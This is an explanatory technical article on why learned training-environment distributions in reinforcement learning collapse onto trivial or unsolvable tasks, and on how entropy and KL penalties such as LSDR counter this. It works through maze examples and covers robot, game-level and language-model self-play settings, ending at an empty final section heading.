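# Why self-generated training environments become trivial or unsolvable, and how regularisation counters it

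## How a learning system comes to choose its own training environments

A self-generated training environment is a practice task that a learning system, or a second system training beside it, creates during training. Older methods relied on a person to supply these tasks. Systems that generate their own environments include robot simulators that adjust their own physics, programs that build mazes for a navigating agent, and language models that write problems for themselves. In all of these, when the part that picks the environments optimises a simple reward, it tends to settle on tasks that the learner has already mastered or tasks that nobody could complete, and learning stalls in both cases. Regularisation is any added term or rule that keeps an optimiser away from such extremes.

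These systems use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. An agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network. The return is the total reward over one attempt, often with later rewards counting slightly less, and training adjusts the network to raise the average return. For a language model, the model itself is the policy and its actions are mostly the words it writes, as Li, Jin and colleagues explain in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). The model either passes or fails many of its tasks, so the success rate, r(z), can stand in for the return.

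A policy that only ever trains in one environment may be useless in the next. Developers therefore keep drawing new environments from a probability distribution. Write z for one concrete environment, q(z) for the training distribution (the probability with which z comes up) and J(z) for the average return that the current policy earns in z. The usual aim, which *Physical AI* (2026) states for robots, is to find the policy that maximises

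E[J(z)], with z drawn from q(z),

which is the return averaged over environments in proportion to how often q draws them. The weighting matters as much as the range. An environment with a probability close to zero hardly affects the policy, even if it lies inside the official range and happens to be the one that the robot will meet in real life.

### Robots, mazes and written problems

Training on real robots is slow and they break, so engineers train them in simulators. No simulator matches the real machine exactly. The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy copes with a range of robots and floors, in the hope that the range includes the real one. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the distribution for a humanoid robot. Static friction is uniform between 0.3 and 1.6, the centre of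 mass shifts by a few hundredths in each direction, the hands gain a random extra mass, and the robot is occasionally pushed for one to three seconds. Each draw of all these values defines one environment z. *HORIZON* (2026) also varies the scale of the robot's body and the authority of its actuators, past the limits of normal operation.

In plain domain randomization an engineer picks fixed ranges, while in the learned version the distribution q(z) has adjustable parameters. In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) divided the range of a physical parameter into 100 bins, and training changed the probability of each bin as the policy improved.

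The maze setting replaces that list of probabilities with a second agent. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) starts from an "underspecified environment", one whose free parameters have not been set. In its navigation example, these parameters are the positions of the obstacles. A teacher chooses the positions, a student tries to reach the goal, and both learn from the result. The teacher has its own policy and reward, so the training distribution is whatever its current policy tends to build. This family of methods is called unsupervised environment design.

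Researchers later applied the idea to language models. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program and records the output. As solver, it sees part of this triple and has to supply the rest. For example, it might predict the output from the program and the input, or find an input that would give the recorded output. The model is rewarded in both roles, and the only human-written problem in the loop is a seed program that returns its input unchanged. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop with an added gate that determines which proposed tasks enter the solver's training pool.

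This last setting belongs to a fast-growing literature. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74% of them dated from 2026, although the searches favoured recent work. Unlike in the robot case, researchers cannot write down q(z), the distribution over problems, for a language model. It exists only implicitly in the proposer's weights, so they have to judge its spread from samples. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests several measures of spread, including the variety of word sequences in the generated tasks and their novelty relative to the seed set.

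### Trivial, unsolved and unsolvable

Mozifian and colleagues call a task solvable if some policy reaches the goal, so an environment is unsolvable if no policy could succeed in it. An environment is unsolved if the current policy fails there but a better one would succeed, and trivial if the current policy already succeeds almost every time. Training can turn an unsolved task into a trivial one within a single run, but it cannot make an unsolvable one solvable, because solvability depends only on the environment.

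Walking on a dry, level floor soon becomes trivial for a simulated robot of normal weight, while walking on a slippery floor may remain unsolved for a long time. If the simulator gives the robot a negative mass, it cannot learn to walk however long it practises. Mozifian and colleagues mention negative mass among the physically implausible settings in their experiments. They also point out that badly chosen simulator parameters can make a task impossible, either because of physical limits or because the simulation becomes unstable.

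In a maze, an empty room with the goal in plain sight is trivial, a long winding corridor may be unsolved, and a goal with walls on every side is unsolvable. For a language model that predicts the output of programs, a program that returns its input is trivial, one with several nested loops may be unsolved for now, and one that prints a fresh random number is unsolvable, because the recorded answer is whatever number one run happened to print. When Pu and colleagues removed the gate, the proposer produced similar programs, whose output depended on side effects or on hash randomisation, a Python feature that can change the order in which some collections print from one run to the next.

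An unsolvable problem and one the learner has not yet solved both show a success rate of zero, and telling them apart can take a great deal of computation. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that determining exact solvability is often intractable in complex environments, so it treats any level that has never been solved as "approximately unsolvable". This is a sensible shortcut, but it can discard problems that are hard but solvable. Suppose a solver gets eight attempts at a problem and has a one in twenty chance of success on each. The chance that it fails all eight is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%, so a rule that discards never-solved problems would discard this one about two times in three.

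### Why neither extreme teaches much

The reason is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation, a training method common in language-model work. The solver makes several attempts at one problem. The algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The score determines how strongly the attempt is reinforced. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the model shifts towards what it did in the successful attempts. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero, so no attempt is reinforced. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) therefore filters out problems that the solver gets right in none or all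 of eight attempts.

For pass-or-fail tasks, the variance of the reward is r(1 − r), where r is the success rate. The variance is highest when r is 1/2 and zero when r is 0 or 1. Researchers call this quantity learnability, and a later section covers its use as a reward for the designer.

Robot and maze tasks usually have richer rewards than pass or fail, so the cancellation is less exact, but the same logic applies. An agent that cannot reach the goal earns nothing whatever it does, so no action looks better than any other. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021), a plain-language account of the maze work, describes a teacher that has built an impossible maze. The teacher has succeeded at its task of lowering the student's score, but has given the student no opportunity to learn.

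For open-ended tasks such as fiction writing, no program can check the answer and r(z) is ill-defined. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that without an observable measure of success, the proposer may swing between trivial prompts and prompts so hard that the learning signal is mostly noise.

### Measuring how far a distribution has narrowed

Collapse here means that the training distribution concentrates on a few environments or a few kinds of environment. A drop in the policy's own accuracy is a separate event, called training failure here, though one can cause the other. Two quantities from information theory measure collapse, and an example with two mazes shows how they work.

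Before training, a researcher fixes a reference distribution p(z), the wide prior, which gives the two mazes, A and B, probability one half each. The learned distribution q starts out equal to p(z) and then gradually gives more probability to A.

Entropy measures the average uncertainty about which environment will come next. It is largest when all environments are equally likely. For two mazes, this maximum is one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy falls to zero when q always picks A.

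KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another. To compute D(p‖q), go through the environments, take the logarithm of the ratio p(z)/q(z) for each, and average these logarithms using the probabilities in p. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. D(q‖p) inverts the ratio and averages with the probabilities in q, and it can behave quite differently:

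| Learned probabilities of A and B | Entropy of q (bits) | D(p‖q) (bits) | D(q‖p) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | infinite | 1.00 |

If q drops maze B altogether, D(p‖q) becomes infinite, because its average is weighted by p, which still gives B half the weight. D(q‖p) is only one bit, because its average is weighted by q, which gives B no weight. Penalising D(p‖q) therefore prevents q from completely abandoning any environment in the prior, while penalising D(q‖p) only discourages it. With a uniform prior, D(q‖p) equals the maximum entropy minus the entropy of q, as each row of the table shows, so penalising it is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

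Neither measure accounts for whether maze B can be solved. The prior is a guess at the range of environments worth covering, and whoever sets it usually does not know where in that range environments become unsolvable. Mozifian and colleagues deliberately chose priors that contained both solvable and unsolvable environments. A distribution that stays close to such a prior will still include some unsolvable ones.

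### Why not fix the distribution by hand?

According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), robotics engineers still choose the ranges for training environments largely by trial and error, though language models have begun to propose some of them. The chosen range can be too narrow or too wide.

A policy trained on too narrow a range of environments is unprepared for conditions outside it. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balanced a pole. One policy trained with fixed physics, and another trained with mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10% either way. On 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the fixed-physics policy averaged a reward of about 440 and the other about 643, though both policies' scores spread widely around those averages, which makes the difference less clear. During training, the fixed-physics policy had scored higher, 428 against 398,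 so the training curves alone would have favoured the policy that did worse in testing.

Too wide a range causes a different problem. A policy trained to handle very varied conditions learns to be cautious in all of them, even on the robot it was meant for. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that implausible combinations of parameters can teach the policy the wrong behaviour, and Mozifian and colleagues found that an over-wide distribution could also slow learning. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges on a humanoid robot, and both the narrow and the wide ranges did worse than the set in between. The error in tracking a commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with the intermediate set. Tracking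 of sideways speed and turning hardly changed, so the right width seems to depend on the skill as well as the robot.

A wide training distribution may also have poor coverage, meaning that it reaches only a small part of the range of environments that matter.

 

Jaques and Dennis trained an agent on grids with randomly scattered blocks and then put it in a simple layout of four rooms, where it failed to find the goal. Random scattering could have produced those walls but almost never did, so the agent had not learned to walk around them.

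Even a well-chosen training distribution goes out of date as the learner changes. Li and colleagues describe this problem for fixed datasets, where material that is too advanced for the model makes training unstable and material the model has outgrown no longer improves it. A distribution that adapts during training could in principle keep pace with the learner, if something stops the distribution from collapsing.

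Researchers have tried several ways to keep self-generated environments from becoming trivial or unsolvable. Mozifian and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the learned distribution moves away from a wide prior. Automatic domain randomisation, as *Physical AI* describes it, widens each parameter's range only when the policy meets a performance target within the current range. Dennis and colleagues reward the designer for regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the student's return, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability instead. Pu and colleagues filter the proposer's tasks before any reach the training data.

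## Why an optimised distribution drifts to trivial or impossible environments

Supporters of these remedies disagree about the cure but share a diagnosis. Call whatever part of the system sets the training distribution the designer. The designer gives each environment a score, and training adjusts q to raise the expected score,

Σ q(z) · score(z).

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) writes the selection of game levels in this form, and *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) does the same for robot tasks. Both papers point out that the maximum puts all the probability on whichever environment scores highest.

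### Why the maximum is a single environment

The sum is a weighted average of the scores, so it cannot exceed the largest score, and it reaches that score only when environments with lower scores have no weight. Suppose the designer moves a probability of 0.1 from an environment that scores 0.2 to one that scores 1.0. The sum rises by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and each further 0.1 moved adds the same amount. The objective is linear in q, which means the gain from moving probability depends only on the two scores and not on how much has already moved. Moving probability therefore keeps raising the sum until the lower-scoring environment has none left.

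Changing what the score measures changes which environment is chosen, but the optimal distribution still puts all its probability on one environment. Even if one environment scores 0.61 and another 0.60, the second gets zero probability.

An optimal distribution can spread over several environments only if they tie exactly for the top score. Even then, collapsing onto one of them is equally optimal, and the details of the training procedure determine which happens. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the same result for a language model answering a question with several correct answers. Any policy that gives only correct answers maximises the expected reward, whether it always gives the same one or spreads evenly over all of them.

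### Four mazes

The following example is a derivation, not a published experiment. The wide prior gives each of four mazes a probability of one quarter. The current policy reaches the goal every time in an empty room, 60% of the time in a short corridor and 20% of the time in a long one. It never reaches the goal in a sealed room, and no other policy could, because walls surround the goal. The return equals the success rate r, and the policy stays fixed for now.

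To see how quickly q narrows, we need a rule for changing it. A common one multiplies each probability by the exponential of its score and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

q(z) ← q(z) · exp(score(z)), renormalised.

Corrado and colleagues use this rule with an adjustable step size and an added penalty. Without the penalty, ten steps from a uniform distribution make q(z) proportional to exp(10 · score(z)). If the score is success, the four weights are about 22,026, 403, 7.4 and 1, so the empty room has 98.2% of the probability. The table gives each maze's score and, in brackets, its probability after ten steps. The regret figures assume that the best policy always succeeds in both corridors.

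| Designer's reward | Empty room | Short corridor | Long corridor | Sealed room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, r | 1.0 (98.2%) | 0.6 (1.8%) | 0.2 (0.03%) | 0 (0.004%) |
| Failure, 1 − r | 0 (0.004%) | 0.4 (0.2%) | 0.8 (11.9%) | 1.0 (87.9%) |
| Learnability, r(1 − r) | 0 (5.6%) | 0.24 (61.3%) | 0.16 (27.6%) | 0 (5.6%) |
| Regret | 0 (0.03%) | 0.4 (1.8%) | 0.8 (98.1%) | 0 (0.03%) |

Rewarding success leads to the trivial maze, and rewarding failure leads to the unsolvable one, like the impossible mazes that Dennis and colleagues describe. Rewarding learnability or regret is better, because it selects a corridor from which the policy can learn, but it still selects only one.

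The learnability row looks healthier than the others, with more than a quarter of the probability on the long corridor, but only because its distribution collapses more slowly. Under this rule, the ratio between the probabilities of the top two mazes grows as the exponential of the score gap multiplied by the number of steps. The gap is 0.4 for success, 0.2 for failure and 0.08 for learnability, so the top maze reaches 98% probability after ten, twenty and fifty steps respectively. A researcher who looked at the learnability designer after ten steps could easily mistake a slow collapse for good coverage.

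Many designers are neural networks, which usually store a raw number for each option and convert these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed gradient ascent on the expected reward for weights of this kind. Their weights belonged to fixed behaviours that a language model mixes, but the algebra is the same for a fixed set of environments. The probability of every option below the top score falls towards zero. If several options tie for the top, the ones that started with more probability grow faster, so the initial imbalance widens, whereas the multiplicative rule leaves it unchanged.

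The starting distribution therefore matters, and a language model that writes its own tasks does not start from a uniform one. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, the model tends to write tidy, familiar tasks that resemble its pretraining data and to neglect rare but demanding material such as subtle metaphors.

### Rarely drawn environments are rarely measured

So far the designer has known all four scores exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from the policy's attempts, and q determines which environments those attempts are in.

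After ten steps of rewarding success, the long corridor comes up about once in 3,000 draws. If the system makes 1,000 draws between updates, there is a 72% chance that none of them is the long corridor. Suppose practice elsewhere has meanwhile raised the policy's success rate in the long corridor from 20% to 90%. The designer will probably keep using the 20% figure, so the corridor will still rarely be drawn and its success rate will rarely be measured again.

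One correction is to divide each observed score by the probability of drawing that environment, so that rare draws count for more. This gives the right answer on average, but a single success in the long corridor then counts about 3,000 times. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), which studies the same problem for an agent choosing between actions, notes that the variance of the updates becomes unbounded as the probability of drawing an action approaches zero. It suggests drawing actions from a separate distribution that gives each action a sufficiently high probability.

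Bad luck early in training can also push the distribution towards an environment that isn't the best even by the designer's own score. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) calls this a "vicious circle", in which a run of unlucky draws favours an inferior option, an aggressive update sharply raises its probability, and the next draws are then even more likely to favour it. In the maze example, suppose the designer is rewarded for success and updates only the maze it has just drawn, without any correction for rarity. If the first draw is the short corridor, its probability jumps from 25% to 38%, while that of the empty room, which has a higher score, falls to 21%. Multiplying the probabilities of an unbroken run gives about a 2% chance that the designer draws the short corridor forever and never learns that the empty room scores higher.

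Missing measurements can cause errors in the opposite direction too. Corrado and colleagues rewarded their sampler for choosing tasks where the agent fell furthest short of a target return. Small batches sometimes left out a solved task. Its estimated return then defaulted to zero, so it looked completely unsolved, and a large update moved substantial probability back to it. Smaller updates reduced these swings.

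Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) provide the best evidence that stale scores matter in practice, in *Prioritized Level Replay*. They trained agents on 16 video games with procedurally generated levels, using 200 training levels per game. Their method scored each level by the size of the agent's errors in predicting its own return, and replayed high-scoring levels more often. It also reserved a share of the replays for levels it had not visited for a long time, whatever their scores. When they varied this share, the method outperformed uniform sampling only when it used both scores and time since the last visit.

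The designer in the table collapsed even with perfect information, so sampling is not the root of the problem. With sampling, the distribution may also settle on the wrong environment, and it has trouble recovering when circumstances change. Mozifian and colleagues saw a learned distribution of robot simulators collapse this way when they estimated returns from that same distribution instead of the wide prior.

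With a softmax designer, an environment whose probability has fallen very low recovers slowly, even if its score is measured perfectly. The gradient on its raw number (logit) equals its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. For the same excess, the gradient is 250 times smaller at a probability of 0.001 than at 0.25.

### When the policy learns

The policy has stayed fixed until now. Training changes its success rates and therefore the scores, which is the main reason to expect a distribution to correct itself.

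If the designer is rewarded for success, this makes no difference. The empty room already has a success rate of 1.0, and no other maze can exceed it. Even if the policy mastered both corridors, all three solvable mazes would tie, and the multiplicative rule would leave their relative probabilities unchanged, with nearly all the probability still on the empty room. Removing the empty room would help only briefly, because the designer would settle on the short corridor, and practice there would raise the policy's success rate until that maze was trivial too.

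Rewarding the designer when the agent fails is just as stable as rewarding it when the agent succeeds, because practice never lowers the failure rate in an impossible environment such as a sealed room. Designers so often end up with trivial or impossible environments because further training does not change the score of either, so they keep producing them.

A designer rewarded for learnability behaves differently, because practice lowers a maze's score once the policy succeeds more than half the time. When the policy's success rate in the short corridor reaches 80%, the corridor's learnability is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the same as the long corridor's. Beyond that point, the designer favours the long corridor. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes this kind of progression as the ideal. Its teacher samples tasks by how fast the student's performance is changing, so it moves to the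 next task as the student masters the current one. It returns to uniform sampling when every learning curve is flat.

Two things can spoil this progression. One is delay, because the multiplicative rule accumulates all past scores. Suppose the designer has favoured the short corridor for fifty steps at the original scores, and the policy then masters it, so its learnability drops to zero. The accumulated scores are 12 for the short corridor and 8 for the long one, which still gains only 0.16 per step. The long corridor needs another 25 steps to catch up, during which the designer mostly samples a maze the policy has already mastered.

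The other problem is forgetting, as neural networks often get worse at tasks they no longer practise. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the designer puts all its probability on the maze with the highest learnability in each round. Practice raises the success rate in that maze by 0.3, up to a maximum of 1.0. The success rate in the corridor left out falls by 0.1, but never below its starting value. The rates for the empty room and the sealed room don't change. Brackets show learnability.

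| Round | Short corridor | Long corridor | Maze drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 (0.24) | 0.2 (0.16) | Short |
| 2 | 0.9 (0.09) | 0.2 (0.16) | Long |
| 3 | 0.8 (0.16) | 0.5 (0.25) | Long |
| 4 | 0.7 (0.21) | 0.8 (0.16) | Short |
| 5 | 1.0 (0) | 0.7 (0.21) | Long |
| 6 | 0.9 (0.09) | 1.0 (0) | Short |
| 7 | 1.0 (0) | 0.9 (0.09) | Long |

Round 8 repeats round 6, and the designer alternates between the two corridors for ever. This is harmless because the policy stays close to mastery in both. With ten corridors, the policy could not stay near mastery in all of them by practising one at a time, because each round would add at most 0.3 to one success rate and could take 0.1 from each of the other nine.

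Corrado and colleagues saw something similar on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. One sampler they tested concentrates on the three unsolved tasks with the lowest returns and replaces a task once the agent has solved it. On several hard tasks, performance collapsed after the sampler moved on, and the agent had to learn the task again, which left repeated peaks and dips in the learning curves. This happened even though every task kept a minimum sampling probability of 2.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the sampler's original version trains from a store of past experience, which protects against forgetting, while the agents in this test discarded old data after each update.

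Theory also gives a reason to expect cycles when the designer's gain is exactly the policy's loss. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that when two such opponents both use regularised learning, a family that includes the multiplicative rule, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. "Regularised" here refers to smoothing within each player's update, not to a penalty that holds q near a prior, so gentler updates alone don't prevent cycling. How far the theorem applies to real training is less clear. Monette and colleagues object to treating environment design as a game over a fixed list of strategies when the policy is a neural network.

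### Difficulty and coverage are separate problems

A good score solves the problem of difficulty. *No Regrets* (2024) gives the strongest argument for learnability. In two simple learning settings, the environment with the highest learnability is also the one with the largest expected improvement in the policy's training objective at the next step. The collapse in the table, where only the short corridor is drawn, is therefore sensible if only the next step matters.

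The policy will eventually have to deal with environments other than the one that ranks highest at a given step. Training on only the top-ranked environment can cover the range over time if the ranking keeps changing, which is how a curriculum is supposed to work. This fails if the policy forgets what it learned earlier, or if some environments never reach the top. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where some environments never reach the top. Other environments have regret that no policy can remove, for example because the agent cannot see everything it would need to know. Once these score highest, a designer that maximises regret samples only them, and learning stagnates even though the policy could still improve elsewhere.

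A score can also undervalue an environment because progress there is slow. Corrado and colleagues trained one agent to control six simulated bodies and tested a sampler that favours tasks where returns are changing fastest. The agent was far from solving the task for the humanoid, one of the two hardest bodies, but its learning curve there rose so gradually that the sampler gave the task at most 17% of the samples. The agent learned the task more slowly than under uniform sampling.

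Results from game levels suggest that training only on the highest-scoring environments is not enough. Jiang and colleagues found that always replaying the single highest-scoring level tended to do worse than a softer rule based on each level's rank. They also recommend lowering a level's score as the agent revisits it, so that replay does not narrow to a few levels. Monette and colleagues report that methods that select high-scoring levels tend to work best when the agent also trains on some unfiltered levels.

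To keep every environment in the distribution, the objective needs a term that is not linear in q, so that the penalty for taking more probability from an environment grows as less of it remains. Entropy works because, as an environment's probability approaches zero, the gain in entropy per unit of probability restored grows without limit and eventually outweighs any finite difference in score. Monette and colleagues add an entropy term for this reason, and Corrado and colleagues subtract a KL divergence from the uniform distribution. In both cases the best q gives every environment some probability, though possibly very little. A fixed minimum probability is a cruder method, equivalent to a penalty that is zero above the minimum and infinite below it. With a minimum of 5% per maze, a designer rewarded for success would give the empty room 85% and each of the other mazes 5%, including the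 sealed room.

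## Penalising departure from a wide prior

Mozifian and colleagues used a penalty of this kind in LSDR (Learning the Sweet-spot Distribution Range), a method for training simulated robots. The engineer specifies a wide prior p(z), and the method learns a training distribution q(z) that favours environments with high returns, subject to a penalty that grows as q(z) moves away from p(z).

Without data from the real robot, an engineer cannot know its friction or mass, or where in a range of simulator settings walking becomes impossible. It is much easier to choose a range wide enough that it almost certainly includes the real robot. LSDR keeps the whole range in training and uses the policy's results to adjust how often each setting appears. A high return shows that a task is solvable, because the current policy has solved it. A low return is weaker evidence that a task is unsolvable, since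 the policy may need more practice, and the penalty stops the designer from treating it as conclusive.

### One round of LSDR

Mozifian and colleagues alternate between training the policy and adjusting the distribution:

1. Draw environments from the learned distribution q and run the policy in them, until it has collected 4,000 steps of experience.
2. Draw a second, smaller set of environments from the prior p, ten in the published experiments on single parameters, and run the policy in each to measure its return J(z).
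3. Raise the probability that q gives to environments with high returns, and subtract β times the KL divergence D(p‖q). Repeat this update ten times with the same ten returns.
4. Update the policy on the experience from the first step.

The policy receives the simulator parameters z as an input, so it can walk differently on ice and on carpet.

The policy practises in environments drawn from q and is measured in environments drawn from the prior, p. This solves the problem of stale scores, because an environment that q has almost abandoned is still measured as often as p draws it. However, measuring this way requires extra simulation that doesn't train the policy, which *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) criticises as poor data efficiency. The measurements are also sparse. With 100 bins and ten draws from a uniform prior, any one bin has only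 about a 10% chance of being measured in a given round. The penalty still acts on every bin in every round, because its gradient depends only on p and q, which the program already has.

### Where the distribution settles

The third step climbs the objective

E_p[J(z) log q(z)] − β · D(p‖q),

where E_p is an average over environments drawn from the prior. (Mozifian and colleagues write α for the penalty weight β.) The first term is not the expected return under q. It rewards q for giving a high log-probability to environments with high returns, and the logarithm makes each further gain in probability worth less than the last.

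To find the best q, expand the divergence. D(p‖q) is E_p[log p(z)] − E_p[log q(z)], and only the second part depends on q. Dropping the constant leaves

Σ p(z) · (J(z) + β) · log q(z).

The penalty therefore has the same effect as adding β to every return. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalent result for language models that learn from stored answers, where adding a positive constant to every reward pulls the model towards the distribution that produced the answers.

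Call w(z) = p(z)(J(z) + β) the weight of environment z, and suppose for now that every weight is positive. Moving a sliver of probability from maze A to maze B changes the sum in proportion to w(B)/q(B) − w(A)/q(A). At the optimum no such move can help, so the ratio w/q must be the same everywhere, which gives

q(z) ∝ p(z) · (J(z) + β).

In the four-maze example, the mazes are equally likely under the prior. With β = 0.5, adding β to their success rates of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 gives 1.5, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.5. Dividing by the sum, 3.8, gives probabilities of about 0.39, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.13. The designer chooses the empty room most often but still chooses the other three mazes.

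This objective also makes it easier for an environment to recover from a low probability. If q is a softmax, the gradient pushes an environment's logit by w(z) minus q(z) times the sum of all the weights. As q(z) approaches zero, this push approaches w(z), whereas it approaches zero for a designer that maximises the expected score. An environment that the designer rarely generates can therefore return quickly once the policy starts to do well there. Le Roux and colleagues value the same property in language models, because it lets a model relearn a good answer that it has almost stopped giving.

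### Reversing the divergence

Most reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses a different objective:

E_q[J(z)] − β · D(q‖p).

Here the first term is the ordinary expected return, with environments drawn from q, and the divergence runs the other way. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(z) equal, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in a short proof, gives

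q(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(J(z)/β).

Each option's probability now depends exponentially on its return. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) helpfully describes the solution as the point where the return minus its penalty, J(z) − β log(q(z)/p(z)), is the same for every option. With β = 0.5, the empty room has a return of 1 and a probability of 0.56, which gives it a penalty of 0.40. The sealed room has a return of 0, but its probability under q is lower than under the prior, so its penalty becomes a bonus of 0.60. Both totals are 0.60, so the designer gains nothing by moving probability between the two rooms.

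A third objective, easily confused with LSDR's, combines the expected return E_q[J(z)] with the divergence D(p‖q). LSDR's update performs gradient ascent on this objective if the measured environments are sampled from q instead of p, because averaging J(z) times the gradient of log q(z) over draws from q gives the gradient of the expected return. Mozifian and colleagues switched to sampling from the prior for their discrete distributions after sampling from q had led to collapse. They note that the switch biases the gradient and that their multivariate Gaussian distributions did not need it.

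*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum of the third objective while studying how language models narrow to a single strategy. The optimum is βp(z)/(λ − J(z)), where λ is above the highest return and is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The table shows the results of all three formulas for the mazes.

| Objective | β | Empty room | Short corridor | Long corridor | Sealed room |
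|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E_p[J log q] − β·D(p‖q) (LSDR) | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| E_q[J] − β·D(q‖p) | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| E_q[J] − β·D(p‖q) | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| E_p[J log q] − β·D(p‖q) (LSDR) | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| E_q[J] − β·D(q‖p) | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.00004 |
| E_q[J] − β·D(p‖q) | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The same β is not equally strong in all three objectives, so comparing the rows for β = 0.5 does little to show which is better. Doubling β to 1 in the second objective gives 0.40, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.15, close to LSDR at 0.5. The two objectives differ much more when β is small. Under LSDR, the empty room is (1 + β)/β times as likely as the sealed room, a factor of 11 at β = 0.1. Under the second objective, the factor is exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at the same β.

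*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the second objective gives every option a nonzero probability if the prior does, and concludes that collapse cannot happen. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a nonzero probability can still be very small. At β = 0.1, the policy would practise in the long corridor about once in 3,000 draws.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to KL penalties in general. It argues that the pressure to collapse comes from the expected return itself, and that a penalty only opposes this pressure, so the result depends on careful tuning of β. This is a fair criticism of both objectives that begin with E_q[J(z)], though LSDR partly escapes it. With returns between 0 and 1 and no penalty, LSDR's formula reduces to q ∝ pJ, which gives the mazes probabilities of 0.56, 0.33,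 0.11 and 0. The sealed room disappears, but all three solvable mazes stay. This protection depends on leaving the returns unchanged, and LSDR changes them.

### M-projection and I-projection

Tiboni and colleagues classify LSDR as an M-projection and self-paced learning, a related family of curriculum methods, as an I-projection. Both projections find the distribution q, within a given family, that is closest to a target. The M-projection (M for moment) minimises D(target‖q), and the I-projection (I for information) minimises D(q‖target).

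The target is the prior reweighted by J + β for LSDR with positive weights, and by exp(J/β) for the second objective in the table. If q can take any shape, as in the maze example, both projections match their targets exactly. The type of projection matters only when q's shape is restricted.

Suppose q must be a single bell curve and the target has two peaks with a gap between them. D(target‖q) is very large if q puts almost no probability on one of the peaks, so the M-projection spreads across both and also puts probability in the gap. D(q‖target) is large mainly when q puts probability where the target is low, so the I-projection may cover one peak and miss the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same contrast in language models, where the first behaviour is called "mode covering" and the second "mode seeking". A designer worried about losing coverage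 has good reason to prefer mode covering.

There is also a practical reason to use D(p‖q). LSDR's prior p is uniform over a bounded range, but when it learns a distribution q over several parameters at once, q is Gaussian and so puts some probability outside that range. D(q‖p) is infinite whenever q puts probability where p has none, so the reverse penalty can't be used here, while D(p‖q) stays finite. Tiboni and colleagues suggest that this is probably why LSDR uses D(p‖q).

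The M-projection fits q by maximum likelihood, as though the target were a set of observations, and this limits how wide q can become. A Gaussian fitted this way to a uniform range of width 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.29. It will not widen further, even if the policy succeeds everywhere, so it keeps sampling the middle of the range more often than the edges. With a uniform prior, the I-projection instead rewards entropy, which pushes q towards an even spread if q's shape allows one.

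### The cost of keeping impossible environments

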